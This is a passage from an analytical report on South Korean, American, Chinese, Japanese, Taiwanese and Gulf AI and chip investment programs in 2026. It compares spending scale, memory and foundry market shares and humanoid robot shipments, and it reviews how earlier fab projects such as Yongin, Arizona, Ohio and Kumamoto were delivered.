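The American total needs two adjustments. Amazon spends about 35% of its capital budget on businesses other than its cloud, which would be $77 billion of its $220 billion for 2026. Subtracting that amount leaves about $650 billion for the four companies. The companies also build abroad. Microsoft has said that slightly more than half of its spending on AI data centers is in the United States. If only half of the four companies' $650 billion stayed in the country, about $330 billion would remain, or 1.0% of American GDP.

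For a fair comparison, Japan's figure has to include private money. The government hopes for 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years, or $31 billion a year. China's figure stays the same because it already excludes the other Chinese plans, which probably cover some of the same data centers.

| Program | Rank by headline | Rank by yearly average | Rank by share of GDP | Adjusted yearly amount | Adjusted share of GDP |
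|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 3 | 2 | $52–88 billion | 2.3–3.9% |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 3 | $330–650 billion | 1.0–2.0% |
| China | 3 | 2 | 4 | $118 billion | 0.5% |
| Gulf states | 4 | | | | |
| Japan | 5 | 5 | 5 | $31 billion | 0.7% |
| Taiwan | 6 | 4 | 1 | $42–45 billion | 4.1–4.4% |

Dividing the totals by years and GDP changes the ranking far more than removing double counting does. Taiwan moves from last to first, and South Korea loses first place on both yearly measures. The adjustments change the ranking by share of GDP only by moving Japan ahead of China, and that depends on private investment the Japanese government only hopes for.

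Taiwan's lead over South Korea is also doubtful. At the stronger exchange rate, the unadjusted South Korean plan is about 4.5% of GDP a year, slightly above Taiwan's adjusted share. The Taiwanese figure also includes everything TSMC spends at home, while the South Korean one leaves out the fabs near Seoul. Samsung's and SK's company-wide plans average at least 263 trillion won ($171 billion) a year, or 7.6% of GDP, well above Taiwan's share. But that figure includes data centers and is based on what the two groups intend to spend over the next ten to 15 years, whereas TSMC is spending its money now.

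## Where the programs supply one another and where they compete

Samsung and SK Hynix earn two-thirds of the world's DRAM revenue, and American cloud companies are driving the growth in demand. The data centers planned in South Korea would use too little memory to keep the new fabs busy, so the fabs also need sales to data centers in other countries. The six programs also compete, most directly in memory, contract chipmaking and humanoid robots. South Korea leads in memory, is a distant second in contract chipmaking and had about 1% of the humanoid market in 2025.

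### How one AI server gets built

Nvidia designs the AI processor in California. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, often on silicon wafers from Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, and prints the circuits using light-sensitive chemicals from Japan. TSMC then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that SK Hynix or Samsung ships from South Korea. A Taiwanese company such as Foxconn usually assembles the server and adds ordinary DRAM for its central processor (CPU). The finished server may go to Texas, to Abu Dhabi if the US government has approved the export, or to South Jeolla.

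Taiwan also supplies South Korea. The bottom layer of HBM4, the newest kind of HBM, is a logic chip, which SK Hynix buys from TSMC and Samsung makes itself.

Ordinary DRAM has become a large expense. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin server racks has 1.5 terabytes of it, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). At the third-quarter average of $1.90 per gigabit, that much DRAM would cost about $23,000, up from about $5,000 a year earlier. Data centers also now need one CPU for every two AI processors instead of one for every four. This helps explain why revenue from DDR, the standard memory in servers and PCs, rose 500% in a year while HBM revenue only about doubled.

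### Why the fabs need foreign data centers

South Korean companies earn as much from the memory in a Texas server as from the same memory in a South Jeolla server. Demand for their fabs' output depends on how many servers the world buys, and most of the spending is American. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that North American cloud companies signed multi-year contracts and then ordered more server memory. TrendForce considers those extra orders the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

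The first phase of South Korea's own data centers would bring Samsung and SK Hynix at most about $112 billion in memory sales, spread over several years. The two companies sold $128 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. Even if every planned Korean data center opens on time, the first phase would add less than three months of sales at the current rate.

TrendForce forecast that memory would take up 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending. At that share, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would spend about $340 billion on memory in 2026. If the four cut that by a third, memory makers would lose as much in sales as the first phase would spend on Korean and foreign memory combined. The Gulf's 6.9 GW of planned data centers could not make up for such a cut, and American rules keep Korean HBM out of China.

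For now the dependence is mutual. Counterpoint finds that buyers care more about securing supply than about negotiating the price, which gives Samsung and SK Hynix a strong position. They will lose much of that advantage when supply catches up with demand.

### Memory: more chips from everyone

The table combines Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* with the firm's third-quarter figures, which 박 (2026) reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

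| Share of DRAM revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | 33% | 38% |
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 33% | 29% |
| Micron (United States) | 26% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | 5% | 9% |

CXMT nearly doubled its share, but the two Korean companies' combined share hardly changed, going from 66% to 67%. Micron's share fell instead. CXMT's share may slip as its rivals ship more HBM4, which sells at higher prices. In HBM, the main competition is between the two Korean companies. SK Hynix had 57% of sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to LaPedus's *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, but Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027.

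CXMT is still a serious long-term competitor because it has also profited from the shortage. Its third-quarter revenue rose more than sevenfold from a year earlier, to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.5 billion), with a gross margin of almost 90%. Its gross profit for the quarter was about 106 billion yuan, nearly a third of the capital in China's third national chip fund. When CXMT applied to list its shares in December 2025, it hoped to raise only 29.5 billion yuan for expansion and research. It is also moving into server memory, the Korean companies' best market. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* notes that CXMT earned more from server memory than from mobile memory for the first time.

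YMTC, China's main maker of NAND flash, set up a company with 20.7 billion yuan ($3 billion) of capital in September 2025 to build a third fab in Wuhan. Oversupply may appear first in flash, since TrendForce expects its price to fall from early 2027. That is a risk for SK Hynix's NAND expansion in Cheongju.

Micron said in June 2025 that it would invest about $200 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in manufacturing, and that its first new Idaho fab would start producing DRAM in 2027. Counterpoint expects most of the industry's large new fabs to start only in 2028.

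The South Korean government wants to double the country's DRAM capacity within five years. If every other producer also doubled its output, demand would have to grow by about 15% a year for the companies to sell it all. Micron described growth at about that rate as normal before the AI boom, so the target is not extravagant. If CXMT quadrupled its output while the others doubled theirs, demand would have to grow only slightly faster, by about 17% a year, assuming each company's share of revenue matches its share of output. Most of the extra supply would come from Samsung and SK Hynix.

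They could therefore probably sell the chips, but the price is much less certain, and a glut could leave them with far less revenue than they have now. A shortage of money will not limit construction. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will generate about $1.3 trillion in free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. That cash, which remains after the investment already in the forecast, would pay for ten more fabs at $130 billion each. If all three companies spend it on capacity, the profits forecast for later years will prove too high.

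Long contracts give sellers some protection but also limit what they can earn. Nearly half of DRAM purchases now have price ceilings, according to Evertiq. Buyers will also try to limit their own risk. In *Seoul Bets Big*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advises customers of the new Korean plants to negotiate protection from "take-or-pay" terms, which make a buyer pay for chips it no longer wants.

### Contract chipmaking: TSMC far ahead

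The foundry ranking for the second quarter of 2026 is TrendForce's, as reported in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

| Foundry | Revenue | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | $40.2 billion | 72.5% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | $3.3 billion | 5.9% |
| SMIC (China) | $3.0 billion | 5.4% |
| UMC (Taiwan) | $2.2 billion | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries (United States) | $1.8 billion | 3.2% |

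TSMC's revenue grew by $4.3 billion from the previous quarter, more than Samsung's foundry earned in total. Samsung's share was 12.4% in early 2023, according to *只差0.5个百分点！中芯国际晶圆代工逼近三星* (张, 2026). Lin Haokui, an analyst quoted in the article, says low yields on Samsung's 3-nanometer chips drove away large customers. Without their orders, Samsung had less money and experience to improve the process. Apple and AMD also worry about sharing designs with Samsung because it sells competing products.

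SMIC's growth is weak evidence of progress in advanced AI processors, because it came partly from chips that manage power and network traffic in servers, which older production lines can make. Samsung still has a better chance than SMIC of taking advanced work from TSMC. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla until 2033, and it is seeking orders from Qualcomm. But the Tesla contract averages only about $2 billion a year, and Lin says foundry orders take at least 18 to 24 months to produce much revenue.

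Intel and Rapidus are not among the top ten, where the tenth company earned $432 million. Intel makes chips mainly for its own products, and Rapidus, which depends on Japanese state money, has not started mass production. They could still succeed on a modest scale without hurting TSMC much. If customers moved orders worth 5% of TSMC's second-quarter revenue to a rival, that rival would gain $2 billion a quarter, enough to increase Samsung's foundry sales by more than 60%.

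The four southwestern fabs will make memory, so they will not help South Korea's foundry business. That business depends more on Samsung's 2-nanometer yields and its plant in Texas.

### Humanoid robots: the 20% target

Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of the world's roughly 19,100 new humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). IDC puts China's share at 77.9%, perhaps because it counts robots by the customer's location rather than the maker's. All three rank the Chinese company AgiBot first, with 8,400 to 9,700 robots.

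South Korea's 1% share of the 2025 market would be about 130 robots, based on the 13,000 shipments Fortune (2026) reports. TechNode gives a forecast of 500,000 shipments in 2030, a fifth of which would be 100,000 robots. But the government's alliance of companies and research bodies aims to put just over 1,000 specialized robots a year into workplaces.

Price is another obstacle. Unitree, China's second-largest humanoid maker, charged an average of 167,600 yuan ($25,000) per humanoid in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Its cheapest model starts at 29,900 yuan ($4,400) (Gasgoo, *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*). Competition is hurting even the leaders. Unitree's revenue rose 70% in the third quarter of 2026, but its profit fell 17% as it spent more on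 research and sales, and prices for some humanoids are falling (胡, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*, 2026).

Chinese companies are already selling humanoid robots in South Korea. A Counterpoint analyst quoted in *China's humanoids go job hunting amid Korea's bets on physical AI* (Chen, 2026) says they have an opening because no Korean company offers humanoids at scale. In the first seven months of 2026, South Korea bought 96 million yuan ($14 million) of Chinese humanoids and robot dogs, about a tenth of China's exports of them. Eight of China's ten best-selling humanoid makers have tested the Korean market. Government purchases of humanoids for schools and the armed forces will help Korean makers only if the rules favor local robots or those robots are competitive.

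South Korea's best chance is in factories. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months. Hyundai Motor plans to use about 25,000 Atlas humanoids at its Hyundai and Kia plants over the next few years (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). That is about three years of world shipments to factories and warehouses at the early 2026 rate.

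But it is unclear how much of this would count as South Korean. Atlas comes from Boston Dynamics, an American company that Hyundai controls. It trains the robots in Georgia and relies on Google DeepMind and Nvidia for their AI models and virtual training, according to *Humanoid dominance* (Byun, 2026). Hyundai also plans an American factory that could make 30,000 robots a year. Hyundai could therefore win a large share of the market without adding much production in South Korea.

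Making robot parts may provide more work in South Korea. Twelve companies around Daegu plan to invest 2.2 trillion won in motors, actuators and other humanoid components (Wang (2026), in *South Korea's US$1.66 billion humanoid robot push puts auto suppliers in focus*). These companies will have trouble selling to Chinese robot makers, which are building their own supply chain. One of those robot makers, AgiBot, backed more than 20 start-ups in a year, including makers of chips and sensors. American robot makers that want to avoid Chinese parts are more likely customers.

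### Processors from Nvidia and Korean alternatives

South Korea's data centers will need far more processors than the country has arranged to buy. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 to the government and large Korean companies. At 2 to 3.1 kilowatts each, the range implied by the Gulf projects, they would use 0.5 to 0.8 GW. Filling the 8.4 GW first phase would take roughly 2.7 million to 4.2 million processors.

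The government wants Korean chips to do some of this work. It supports five chip designers: Rebellions, FuriosaAI, HyperAccel, DeepX and Mobilint. The Asia Business Daily (2026) describes a plan, nicknamed "K-Nvidia", to develop low-power processors for inference (running trained AI models). The National Growth Fund is to help pay for it. Inference is a sensible place to start because it can use fewer processors at a time than training, and electricity is a large part of its cost.

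South Korean chip designers such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions have working products but operate nowhere near Nvidia's scale. Customers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's processors. A Korean design can still depend on Taiwan. TSMC makes FuriosaAI's main data center processor, which uses HBM from SK Hynix, while Samsung makes Rebellions' processors. Replacing a tenth of the processors in the first phase would take at least 270,000 Korean chips, and more if each did less work than the one it replaced.

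### Korean memory plants in China

Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Common estimates from before the boom put Xi'an at more than a third of Samsung's NAND output and Wuxi at a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM output. All three plants use American chipmaking machines, so the companies need the US government's permission to bring in new ones.

The Commerce Department withdrew the companies' standing permission in August 2025, with effect from the end of the year, and then replaced it with yearly approvals. The first covered only 2026, so the companies need another for 2027. If the department refused, the plants could keep running for a time, but they would fall behind newer fabs, and the companies would struggle to replace worn-out machines.

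Refusing renewal during the shortage would also raise memory prices for American cloud companies, so renewal is likely for now. That reason will disappear if memory becomes plentiful. Uncertainty about renewal gives Samsung and SK Hynix a business reason to add capacity in South Korea, apart from anything the government offers in Gwangju. But the new fabs will also need American machines, and Washington could use that need to press for more investment in the United States.

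### Which aims can all succeed?

More data centers in the United States and the Gulf mean more sales for South Korea and Taiwan. Several countries can also raise memory production at once if demand grows fast enough. If world DRAM output grew to two and a half times its current level while Korean output doubled, South Korea's share would fall from 67% to about 54%, but it would still lead and its companies would sell twice as much memory.

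The programs cannot all gain market share. If Micron wins back the share it lost in the past year and CXMT keeps growing, Samsung and SK Hynix must lose some of their lead. If South Korea took 20% of the humanoid market, China's share would fall from about 97% to at most 80%. The American and South Korean governments also compete when both want Samsung's next fab, since it can be built in only one country.

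In contract chipmaking, the programs' commercial aims are more compatible than their political ones. TSMC can keep growing while Rapidus and Intel give Japan and the United States a backup supply. But Taiwan gets less protection from its chip industry as that backup improves.

China's drive for self-sufficiency threatens Nvidia more than South Korea, at least in AI hardware. American rules already keep Korean HBM out of China, so Chinese HBM would take few sales from Samsung and SK Hynix there. The two companies have more to lose in ordinary server memory, which they can still sell in China and CXMT now makes in large quantities.

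Until supply catches up with demand, the programs also compete for the same equipment. SK, GS and Naver will need Nvidia processors and TSMC's packaging at the same time as the American cloud companies and the Gulf states. The three Korean groups and other investors plan to spend $357 billion on the first phase, about half of what the four largest American spenders plan to spend in 2026 alone.

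## How much of earlier plans was built

As of late 2026, none of the ten fabs that Samsung and SK Hynix have planned at Yongin since 2019 is making chips. SK Hynix's first fab is nearly finished but at least two years late, and Samsung has not started building its own. Elsewhere, TSMC opened its first fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto in the years it had promised. Intel's Ohio project is at least five years behind schedule, and the Wuhan company HSMC closed without making a chip.

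| Plan | What it promised | Original date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix at Yongin (2019) | Four fabs for 120 trillion won | First fab in 2025 | First fab about 86% built; production due in late 2027 |
| South Korea's national chip plan (2021) | 510 trillion won of investment | 2030 | Export target almost certainly met, mainly through higher prices |
| Samsung at Yongin (2023) | Five fabs for 300 trillion won, later six for 360 trillion | Site work by the end of 2026, first fab in 2030 | Site work starting; first fab now due in October 2029 |
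| Pyeongtaek and Yongin cluster (2024) | 622 trillion won | 2047 | Mostly the two Yongin projects above |
| TSMC in Arizona (2020) | One fab for $12 billion | 2024 | In production since late 2024 |
| Intel in Ohio (2022) | Two fabs for $20 billion | 2025 | First fab due in 2030 or 2031 |
| HSMC in Wuhan (2017) | Advanced fabs for 128 billion yuan | Early 2020s | Closed in 2021 |
| SMIC in Shenzhen (2021) | One fab for $2.35 billion | 2022 | In production since 2022 |
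| TSMC in Kumamoto (2021) | One fab for about $7 billion | End of 2024 | In production since December 2024 |
| The Line, Neom (2021) | A 170-kilometer city | Over a million residents by 2030 | Work largely stopped in 2025 |

### SK Hynix at Yongin: six years before construction

SK Hynix's first Yongin fab is the best guide to how long a new South Korean chip site takes, because the same company is due to build two of the four southwestern fabs. The Korea Times (2019) reported that SK Hynix would spend 120 trillion won on four fabs at Yongin once the site was ready in 2022. The company had hoped to break ground in 2021 and complete the first phase by 2025, according to Daum's *After a year delay, SK hynix ready to break ground*.

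Compensating landowners took longer than expected. The fabs also needed water, and SK Hynix didn't reach an agreement with the nearby city of Yeoju until November 2022. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Secures Water Supply for Yongin Cluster... Construction Gains Momentum* reports that the company agreed to consider chip training and help for vulnerable people in Yeoju, and that the government offered to support projects to protect the city's water quality.

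By then memory prices were falling. SK Hynix started cutting its capital spending in the second half of 2022, according to AnandTech's *Construction of $106B SK hynix Mega Fab Site Moving Along*. In March 2024 the site for the first fab was only about 35% complete, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix earmarks $91 bn to construct world's largest chip fab*.

Construction has gone much faster than the preparations did. SK Hynix broke ground on the fab in February 2025 and aimed to finish it in May 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. The company has since brought forward the opening of the first cleanroom, the dust-free hall where the machines stand, from May to February 2027. *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026) reports that the frame was complete in early November and that the first production wafers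 are due in the fourth quarter of 2027.

If SK Hynix keeps to that date, the fab will have taken almost nine years from announcement to production, with about two-thirds of that time passing before construction began. Faster construction alone would therefore have saved little, and the government's promise to shorten approvals addresses the larger part of the delay.

The other three Yongin fabs are not as far along. SK Hynix plans to start building the second in July 2027 and open that fab's first cleanroom in June 2029, according to w.media's *SK hynix invests US$ 38.1 billion in two new AI memory fabs*.

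### Samsung's site: permits on time, land in dispute

Samsung's complex at Yongin is a separate project. In March 2023 the government expected five fabs, 300 trillion won of investment by 2042, and construction to start by the end of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Key to Developing National Industrial Complexes is 'Speed'*. In December 2024 it formally designated the site, by then planned to have six fabs and up to 360 trillion won of investment. The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Semiconductor Industrial Complex to Begin Construction by Late 2026* gave 2030 as the opening date for the first fab.

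The government has roughly kept to this schedule. It approved the complex in 21 months, compared with an average of four and a half years for such national complexes, according to *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks* (Ko, 2026). Korea Land and Housing Corporation (LH), the state developer, chose a builder on 30 September 2026 and planned to start site work in October. However, *삼성전자, SEDEX서 용인 반도체 청사진 공개…HBM4E도 선봬* (권, 2026) reported in mid-October that site preparation would begin in 2027. The two reports may refer to different stages. Even a 2027 start would be only slightly behind the 2023 target.

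Land is the main unsettled question. LH began paying compensation in late December 2025. By September 2026 it had completed the procedures for 99% of the private land by area but had bought only 43% by agreement, according to NewsTomato's *LH, 용인 반도체 국가산단 부지 조성공사 10월 착공* (2026). Most of the remaining owners rejected LH's offers and applied for a ruling on the price. The state can take land through such a ruling, so the owners are unlikely to stop the project, but homes, farms and businesses still have to move. Archaeologists are also surveying 27 places on the site for buried remains.

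Power is a problem for later years. In 2023 Samsung estimated that the complex would need 0.4 GW by the end of 2030 and more than 7 GW by 2042, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Early Groundbreaking of Yongin National Industrial Complex by Late 2026*. Three gas power plants planned for the site could supply the early fabs, but residents object to the transmission towers the rest of the complex would need.

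Samsung wants to start building its first fab in Yongin in 2028 and open it in October 2029, about a year earlier than planned, according to *용인 과학축제에 펼쳐진 '반도체 도시'…삼성전자 팹 2029년 가동* (박, 2026). That allows at most 22 months, while SK Hynix expects to need about 33 months from groundbreaking to production at its own Yongin fab. At that pace, Samsung would open in autumn 2030, roughly the original date, even if it broke ground in January 2028.

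### The same fabs in successive totals

In May 2021 President Moon Jae-in's government announced more than 510 trillion won of chip investment by 2030. *South Korea joins global chipmaking race with $450 billion spending plan* (Kim and Kim, 2021) put this at about $450 billion from 153 companies. The plan averaged about 51 trillion won a year. Samsung alone spent about 48 trillion won a year on its chip business in 2022 and 2023, including plants abroad. The companies could therefore come close to the total by continuing as they were, and reaching it would not prove that the plan caused any extra investment.

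The plan also set a target of raising chip exports from $99.2 billion in 2020 to $200 billion in 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily. South Korea has almost certainly passed that already, because Samsung and SK Hynix earned $128 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But most of the recent increase came from higher prices, so meeting the target is weak evidence of how many of the planned factories exist.

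In March 2023 the South Korean government expected 550 trillion won of investment in six industries by 2026. That July the prime minister promised more than 600 trillion won for specialized chip, battery and display complexes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Prime Minister*. In January 2024 the government laid out a plan for 622 trillion won of investment by 2047 in chip plants between Pyeongtaek and Yongin, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea lays out US$470 billion plan to build chipmaking hub*.

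Most of the 622 trillion won had been announced before. More than three-quarters of it was for two complexes at Yongin, with 360 trillion won for Samsung's and 122 trillion won for SK Hynix's. SK Hynix had already announced 120 trillion won for its complex in 2019. The main addition at Yongin was 60 trillion won for Samsung. The plan also aimed for 7.7 million wafers a month by 2030, but only three of the ten Yongin fabs are due to open any production space by then.

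The amounts in the June 2026 plan differ more from earlier plans than the sites do. SK Hynix now expects to spend 600 trillion won on the same four Yongin fabs, five times its 2019 figure. It will complete the fourth building in 2033 and add equipment gradually, according to Edaily, so much of the money may pay for machines installed later. More expensive machines and larger fabs probably also explain part of the increase.

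Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026) allots 1,650 trillion won to Yongin and existing chip sites by 2040. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026) gives a higher figure of 2,030 trillion won for Yongin and Pyeongtaek, and neither source explains the difference. Based on the lower figure, 2,350 trillion of the 3,200 trillion won that Samsung and SK Hynix intend to spend on chips, or 73%, is for sites they already had or had announced. The $880 billion headline figure overlaps less with earlier plans, because its 800 trillion won for fabs is all for the southwest.

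Little of this is a firm commitment. In its filing, Samsung calls its plan a "guideline" and leaves the board decision date blank. SK Hynix, by contrast, has committed 31 trillion won to its first Yongin fab, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In... SK hynix Bets 31 Trillion Won*. Even if all $38.1 billion it approved for two more fabs went to Yongin, its commitments there would total about 90 trillion won, or 15% of the 600 trillion.

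### Ohio and Arizona

In January 2022, Intel announced plans to build two chip factories near Columbus, Ohio, for $20 billion and start production in 2025. It had land, political support and decades of experience, and it broke ground later that year. In February 2025, it moved the first factory's opening to 2030 or 2031.

The main obstacle was a lack of orders. Intel had expected to fill its new fabs partly with chips designed by other companies, but few signed up. Its own sales were weak too, and it lost $18.8 billion in 2024. The federal grant it won that year reduced the cost of building the fabs but did not bring in customers.

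TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, at a cost of $12 billion, and promised production in 2024. In July 2023 it said a shortage of skilled workers would delay production until 2025, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, but production started in the fourth quarter of 2024. By then Apple had publicly committed to buying chips from the plant, so TSMC had a strong reason to solve its labor problems instead of waiting for a better market.

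### Wuhan and SMIC

HSMC, founded in Wuhan in 2017, planned to invest 128 billion yuan in advanced logic chips. Its founders had no record in chipmaking. They hired a former TSMC head of research in 2019. They also bought a lithography machine from ASML and then used it as collateral for a bank loan. HSMC had spent about 15 billion yuan by the end of 2019. It ran out of money in 2020, and the district government took it over. It dismissed its staff in 2021.

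Local officials had supported HSMC with land and money, and it had part of a factory. But one famous executive could not make up for the lack of a working process, a team that had run a fab together and customers waiting for its chips.

SMIC had been running fabs for two decades when it agreed with the Shenzhen government in March 2021 to build a plant for 40,000 wafers a month. The plant was designed to make older types of chips, which SMIC already knew how to produce. It opened in 2022 as planned. A larger SMIC fab in Beijing fell a few months behind schedule because an important machine arrived late. SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about three times its quarterly average in 2020.

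SMIC also kept building through the chip slump of 2023. State investors owned part of its new fabs, and export controls gave Chinese designers a reason to order from domestic chipmakers. Steady prices therefore help, but they are not essential if owners are willing to keep funding construction through a downturn. SMIC's success with older chips is weaker evidence that it can expand its most advanced production lines.

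### Kumamoto

TSMC announced its first Japanese plant in November 2021 and began construction in April 2022, with crews working around the clock. It held the opening ceremony in February 2024 and began production that December, as promised.

The plant had several advantages. Sony was both a shareholder and a customer, TSMC had already made the same types of chips for years, and the Japanese government paid a large part of the cost. Local authorities wanted the plant and prepared roads and a water supply for it.

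The second Kumamoto fab has gone less smoothly, despite having the same builder and generous subsidies. TSMC first planned to open it by the end of 2027, then slowed the project while demand for older chips was weak. TSMC has since redesigned the fab, which is now due to make 3-nanometer chips in 2028.

### Neom: a state-led total

Saudi Arabia announced Neom, a new region on the Red Sea, in 2017 and valued it at $500 billion. Its centerpiece, The Line, was to be a city 170 kilometers long with more than a million residents by 2030. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that officials expected to finish only 2.4 kilometers by 2030, or 1.4% of the length. Work largely stopped in 2025.

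Neom is weak evidence about how quickly Humain will build, because a city is a different kind of project from a fab or data center. It is better evidence about what happens when a government sets a spending total before investors have agreed to pay. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund started work on Neom with public money and expected foreign investors to follow, but few did. The same fund backs Humain, whose plans depend partly on what the fund can still afford.

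### What separated the projects that opened

In most cases, the finished plants had customers and were built by an experienced company, they had power and permits before or soon after construction started, and prices stayed high enough to justify finishing them.

| Project | Customers | Power and permits | Experienced builder | Steady prices or demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | Yes | Yes | Yes, but short of local workers | Yes, for advanced chips |
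| TSMC, Kumamoto (first fab) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| SMIC, Shenzhen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but state investors kept paying |
| SK Hynix, Yongin (first fab) | Yes, by 2025 | Not until late 2022 | Yes | No, prices fell in 2022 |
| Intel, Ohio | Too few | Yes | Yes | No |
| HSMC, Wuhan | No | Partly | No | Never tested |

These cases are well known because they went unusually well or badly, so they are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate how often announced fabs fail. Experienced companies also find customers and lenders more easily, so the effects of the four conditions cannot be fully separated.

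These cases suggest that the consequences depend on which condition is missing. A lack of permits delayed SK Hynix's project by years but did not end it. A lack of customers left Intel with a half-built site and little reason to hurry, while inexperience ended HSMC's project. Falling prices can halt construction even at a strong company. Samsung paused work on its fifth line at Pyeongtaek in early 2024 and resumed only in November 2025, when demand had recovered.

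### The southwestern cluster by the same test

Samsung and SK Hynix have the necessary experience, since few companies have built more memory fabs. However, both will have to staff several new sites at once.

The South Korean memory makers have buyers for their current output but not yet for what the southwestern fabs would produce. The lack of buyers matters less for memory than it did for Intel's foundry, because a memory maker doesn't need to win a chip designer's order years in advance. But without long-term contracts, the fabs' revenue would depend on the market price of memory.

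Steady prices are therefore the most doubtful condition. Bizhankook points out that memory makers have repeatedly expanded in a boom until oversupply caused a crash. Either company could pause work in the southwest, as Samsung did at Pyeongtaek.

Power and permits are not in place. *용인만으론 부족하다…삼성·SK, 서남권 반도체 벨트 띄운 이유* (김, 2026) attributes the choice of the southwest to its large sites and the prospect of securing power and water. At Yongin, SK Hynix took most of six years to turn similar prospects into a usable site. The airport site should avoid Yongin's disputes with landowners, but the state must first move the air base.

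The first fab will need only part of the cluster's 6.3 GW. A few hundred megawatts would be enough to begin with if power demand grows as slowly as Samsung expected at Yongin. This makes an early opening more feasible, but the state would still have to build the larger power lines before the later fabs could run.

Samsung's new packaging plant at Onyang shows how much an existing site helps. Local authorities issued permits in about a third of the usual time, and foundation work was under way by 12 November 2026. *이재용 "온양, 최첨단 HBM 거점으로"…공장 가동 1년 앞당긴다* (박, 2026) reports that the plant should open in June 2028, a year early. Equipment accounts for 40 trillion won of its 46 trillion won cost. Fast permits were enough to start building because Samsung already owned the campus, but they would not be enough in Gwangju.

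If the air base moves by the end of 2028 and construction then takes as long as it did at SK Hynix's first Yongin fab, the southwest would produce its first chips in autumn 2031. That is two years later than the industry minister's target, and President Lee's term will have ended by then. Starting construction on part of the airport site earlier could save some of that time, while a dispute over the base or a fall in memory prices could add years.

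A board decision to spend a specific amount would be the clearest sign that a company intends to keep to its schedule. SK Hynix's board approved the first 9.4 trillion won for Yongin in July 2024, seven months before the company broke ground. A fab due to open in Gwangju in 2029 would need a similar decision by early 2027.
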